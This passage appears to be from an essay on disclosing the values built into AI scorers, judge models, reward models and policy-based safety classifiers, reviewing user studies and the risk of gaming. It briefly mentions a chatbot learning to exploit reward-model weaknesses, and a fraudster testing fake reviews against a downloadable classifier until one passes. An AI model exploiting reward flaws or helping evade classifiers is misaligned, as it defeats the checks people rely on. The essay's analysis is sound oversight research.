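The better tools, which read or edit activations, also require access to the model itself. Companies that sell commercial judges and reward models rarely provide it. Karvonen and Marks could measure the bias of GPT-4o and Claude but try their remedy only on open models. A hospital that rents a scorer over the internet will usually get a number and perhaps a written reason, which is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain and among the least reliable.

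## What users can do with disclosed values

How useful a disclosure is depends on what its reader can change. Suppose a hospital learns that its tool for scoring health answers gives credit for including Brazilian ambulance numbers. The hospital can demand a corrected rubric, buy a different tool or ignore the scores. A patient whose answer the tool withheld can do none of these things, even after reading the same disclosure.

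| Reader | What they need to know | What they can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer choosing a reward model | What it rewards on requests like the company's own, and which base model and preference data it came from | Switch models, retrain, or adjust a component | Every alternative has preferences of its own |
| An official acting on a score, such as a tax auditor | What the score predicts, which errors its developer treated as worse, and which facts it leaves out | Override the score, or ask for a different threshold | Little time, and usually no access to the model |
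| A person who has been scored, such as a job applicant | That a tool scored them, what information it used, and what would have changed the result | Correct a mistake, appeal or sue | They can't choose another tool, and may not know about this one |

### Showing people how a score works

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested whether people want to see a tool's workings. Their "E-meter" rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It gave fixed weights to 600 words and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. One version showed only the score, while the other also coloured each word by its weight.

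Seventy-four people watched animations of both versions, then used each to write about a recent emotional experience. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (an average of 4.57, against 4.24). Afterwards, they split evenly over which they would rather use again and trusted the two about equally.

About nine of the 37 people who chose the plain version thought it took the context of their writing into account. It did not, since both versions used the same word weights. The colours also let users see the E-meter's mistakes. For example, it marked "isolated" as unimportant, though that word expressed one person's most negative thought.

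In a second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students. Some objected that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, although other research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. Others assumed the score was a simple ratio of positive to negative words, and were confused when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones. Springer and Whittaker concluded that a tool should start with a simple explanation and give more detail when people ask.

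A simple account seems sensible for someone learning to use a tool. But these studies also suggest that it could hide errors, and a rejected applicant may need to find an error. The people in the studies were unusually well placed to find errors because the E-meter was scoring their own feelings. An applicant has no comparable way to check a score for "fit".

### Inspecting the decisions behind an answer

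In a more recent study, *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users explore possible answers to a question as a tree of decisions. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The first decision is whether the landlord wants the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction, or a chance to complain. Later decisions cover whether helping would harm anyone and whether to refuse. A user can change any decision and see which answers follow, or start from an answer and trace it back to the decisions that led to it.

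Fifteen students tried the system, five each on philosophy, poetry and AI alignment. In the alignment task, which is the closest to writing a rubric, each student chose a contentious request, ranked four answers to it, and described the ideal answer and the factors an AI assistant must get right. They then spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised what they had written.

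Two of the five students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted a reply about skin-whitening products to start with the harm they do, but now preferred a reply that gave the historical and commercial background and asked what the person wanted to know. A third student kept the same ideal answer to a request about curing cancer with cow urine, but added three factors, including deferring to a medical professional. This student had noticed that one bad assumption early in the tree spoiled every answer that followed from it. The other two still wanted the assistant to refuse, and added a further consideration or an offer of help.

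Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom said it fell because they saw things more clearly. A fall in confidence can be a good result, since people should be less sure of a standard once they discover that it rests on a disputable choice.

The study can't show how much of this was due to the tree, because everyone used the ordinary method first and the tree second, and another half hour with almost any material might have prompted revisions. Language models generate the tree to lay out defensible choices, so it doesn't disclose the decisions a particular model made. It could help an engineer decide what a reward model should reward, but the engineer would still have to test what the model actually rewards.

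### Criteria that change during grading

A published rubric is most useful if its writers had a settled standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out their standard while applying it. Nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the practitioners marked outputs good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

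The practitioners had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Their criteria changed in two ways as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two practitioners at first failed any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun, but later required only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

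A developer who collects labels over several weeks may be mixing different standards, even if one careful person assigns every label. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new model will make new mistakes. Their sessions allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, so they could not test whether the criteria eventually stop changing.

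In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied whether evaluation criteria change after the evaluator reads a model's answers. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three requests, then read three answers to each request and revised the criteria. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. The average number of new criteria they wrote about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 before reading to 0.6 afterwards.

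Some of the changes look like learning, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. In other cases, people and models turned features of the answers, such as bulleted lists, into requirements. The language models did this most, and did not add criteria for things the answers left out. A company that writes its rubric after reading its own chatbot's answers could easily set a standard that the chatbot already meets. The study had no group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

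*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Attune, a tool in which a language model compares records in pairs, assigns scores, and derives criteria and rules that the user can edit. Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation each used it for 35 to 40 minutes, and drift seemed to stop early. One expert noticed that essays about the benefits of computers were getting 8 while essays about their harms got 7, a preference nobody had asked for. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age, because blood loss is more dangerous for children.

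The experts rated their sense of control at 4 out of 5 on average. But after a first check they rarely returned to the criteria, and spent most of their time adjusting scores. Some added a criterion, saw that no records were marked as meeting it, and concluded that Attune's list was complete. But the language model might have failed to recognise the new criterion in the records. People may stop questioning criteria because the criteria are good or because a tidy list looks finished, and this study doesn't show which.

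### Policies that users write

Some tools, such as Llama Guard, let users set the values by supplying a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models of this kind, which return their reasoning along with each verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on discussions of cheating, and a shopping site could write one on fake reviews. Either could change its policy without retraining the model.

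OpenAI still chose the base model and how to train it to read policies. The approach came from an internal tool, which OpenAI had trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. If a forum bans "harassment" without defining it, the models' verdicts may well reflect how OpenAI's experts understood the word.

The models are also far from perfect at applying policies. OpenAI tested them with several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. This measure is strict. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would score about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of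 labelled examples can still do better. A small forum that can't afford so many labels may have to choose between applying its own policy roughly and applying another company's definitions more accurately.

Some models accept a policy without really following it. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), the safety model Qwen3Guard-Gen takes the user's policy as input but keeps its own fixed categories. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model trained on one extreme policy labeled every image safe and scored 0% on all the other policies. The same researchers built a model meant to adapt better, but in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) it scored 62.5 out of 100 on one set of policies and 39.5 on another.

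Users can check this by reversing a rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed HealthBench criteria for 1,000 conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in tests with Google's Gemma and 32.2% in tests with Meta's Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. A hospital could run the same test on a few dozen of its own criteria before trusting a scorer to apply them.

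Careful wording helps only to a degree. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that examples bring automated graders closer to human graders, while too much complexity moves them further apart. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other, but no more with people. A user who keeps rewording a rubric until several judges agree may only have found an interpretation that the models share.

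### Overriding a score and appealing against one

Officials seldom write the policy, but they can sometimes influence a tool's design. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, about machine-learning projects in five countries. One contractor was building a score for the risk of knife crime among gang members. He cut the number of inputs from 18,000 to 8 so that the police could see how the score worked. He also built versions with and without sensitive characteristics, showed the police how much accuracy each characteristic added, and let them decide whether to use it. This is a good model of disclosure because the police learned how each option would affect accuracy while they could still choose. The gang members who would be scored apparently had no part in the decision.

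Officials can override a tool once it is in use. One police force's ethics committee told staff to work down the tool's ranked list but always to put professional judgement first. A modeller in a justice ministry warned that staff may then use a score only when it agrees with their intuition, in which case it adds little. Overrides are more valuable when the official has information the model lacks. In one project, intelligence officers could correct a burglary forecast because they knew the locks on a building had just been changed. Officials therefore need to know which facts a score leaves out at least as much as which ones it uses.

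A scored person's main remedy is an appeal. One of Veale's tax analysts valued transparency most when a decision had to be explained to a taxpayer or defended before a tribunal. A list of inputs may be enough to reveal a wrong date or a missing payment. Appealing against the choice of target is much harder. A patient refused extra help could argue that the hospital's score predicted spending instead of illness, but she would need the records of thousands of other people to show that this disadvantaged black patients. Such appeals need an auditor, a regulator or a group of claimants. Smart and colleagues worry that automated raters leave people less opportunity to contest a judgement. None of the user studies described here followed a scored person through an appeal.

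### People who game visible criteria

A common objection to disclosure is that people will change the things a tool measures without changing what those things are meant to indicate. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school. If parents find out, they can buy more books.

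The researchers define the price of transparency as

designer's error when people respond strategically ÷ designer's error when they report honestly.

In their model, a person has a true quality X but wants the designer to believe that it is X + Θ. The designer knows how much people exaggerate on average and discounts their reports, so exaggerating fully does not pay. At equilibrium, people report X + αΘ. If Θ is unrelated to X,

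α = (√(1 + 4r) − 1) ÷ 2r,

where r is the variance of Θ divided by the variance of X. Suppose X has a variance of 1 and r is 2. Then α is 0.5, and even the designer's best estimate of X has an average squared error of 1/3.

If the designer also has to sort people into four grades, the total error is about 0.41, compared with 0.12 when reports are honest, so the price of transparency is about 3.5. With two grades, such as pass and fail, the error is 0.58, compared with 0.36 when reports are honest, so the price of transparency is about 1.6. Gaming therefore increases the error by a larger proportion when the score is more fine-grained.

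The model probably overstates the harm from disclosure, because it assumes that people are completely honest when the tool is secret. Job applicants already guess what recruitment software scores highly. The model also leaves out the benefits to the people scored, such as the chance to correct a mistake.

Veale's interviewees also worried about gaming, though mostly as a future risk rather than something they had experienced. One tax agency published the areas it was modelling but kept the weights secret. Another withheld the weights from its own auditors, in case they based their investigations on the weights instead of the model's results. But prison services in the UK and the Netherlands had published the weights of their reoffending scores.

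Gaming matters less when changing the scored feature also improves what the developer cares about. If chatbot makers learn that the health scorer gives nine points for an emergency number, they will add the number to more answers. That helps patients with chest pain but may needlessly frighten others. A shopping site has a stronger case for keeping its policy on fake reviews secret, because anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, and a fraudster with the policy could test reviews at home until one passed.

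Keeping a reward model's criteria secret gives an engineer almost no protection, because training pushes a chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not anyone has published the criteria. Disclosure at least gives the engineer a chance to notice a weakness in the criteria before the chatbot learns to exploit it.

### Experts who have to explain themselves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often have good reasons that only other experts can assess. If they must justify their decisions to outsiders, they may invent more acceptable reasons or make only the decisions that outsiders will accept. A physician judging a chatbot's answers might know from long experience that one of them would leave a frightened patient feeling dismissed. If every criterion has to be easy to defend, she may replace that judgement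 with "includes a sentence acknowledging the patient's concern", which an answer can satisfy without being any less dismissive.

Veale's interviews show signs of this pressure. Staff at two tax agencies could have built neural networks but often chose simpler models because their colleagues wanted to understand the logic. It is unclear whether this made the results worse. Experts can also put a good deal of their knowledge into words. One dietitian in the study by Szymanski and colleagues specified cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. Nguyen's objection is strongest where expertise is hard to put into words, as it was for some of EvalGen's users.

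Nguyen presents this as a drawback to weigh against the bias and corruption that transparency can expose, so his argument doesn't support general secrecy. His argument applies most directly to retrospective value transparency, in which developers give their reasons. An audit of a scorer's effects doesn't require the physician to explain herself. A developer could also have other physicians review the physician's reasons, and publish the audit results for everyone else.

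### Trust without understanding

Disclosure can also make people trust a tool without understanding it any better. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when they had controls that did nothing. Chopra and colleagues warn that Attune's criteria could create a false sense of objectivity, because the criteria come from the reasons the language model gave for its comparisons, and those reasons may not be what caused the comparisons. But secrecy can also mislead people, as when some thought the plain E-meter understood context.

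Asking people whether a tool shares their values can't establish whether it does. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire, developed with 607 people and with its structure checked on another 259. It measures whether users feel that a system understands what matters to them and acts accordingly. The researchers stress that it measures perception, since users see only the system's behaviour. Someone could give top marks to a judge model without noticing that it favours its maker's products.

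Researchers could test whether people understand a disclosure by having them read it and predict which of two answers the tool will score higher, then comparing their accuracy with that of people who hadn't read it. Boyd's datasheet study came closer to this than most, because she recorded which problems engineers noticed. A similar test for officials could measure whether a disclosure helps them override more of the wrong scores without overriding more of the right ones.
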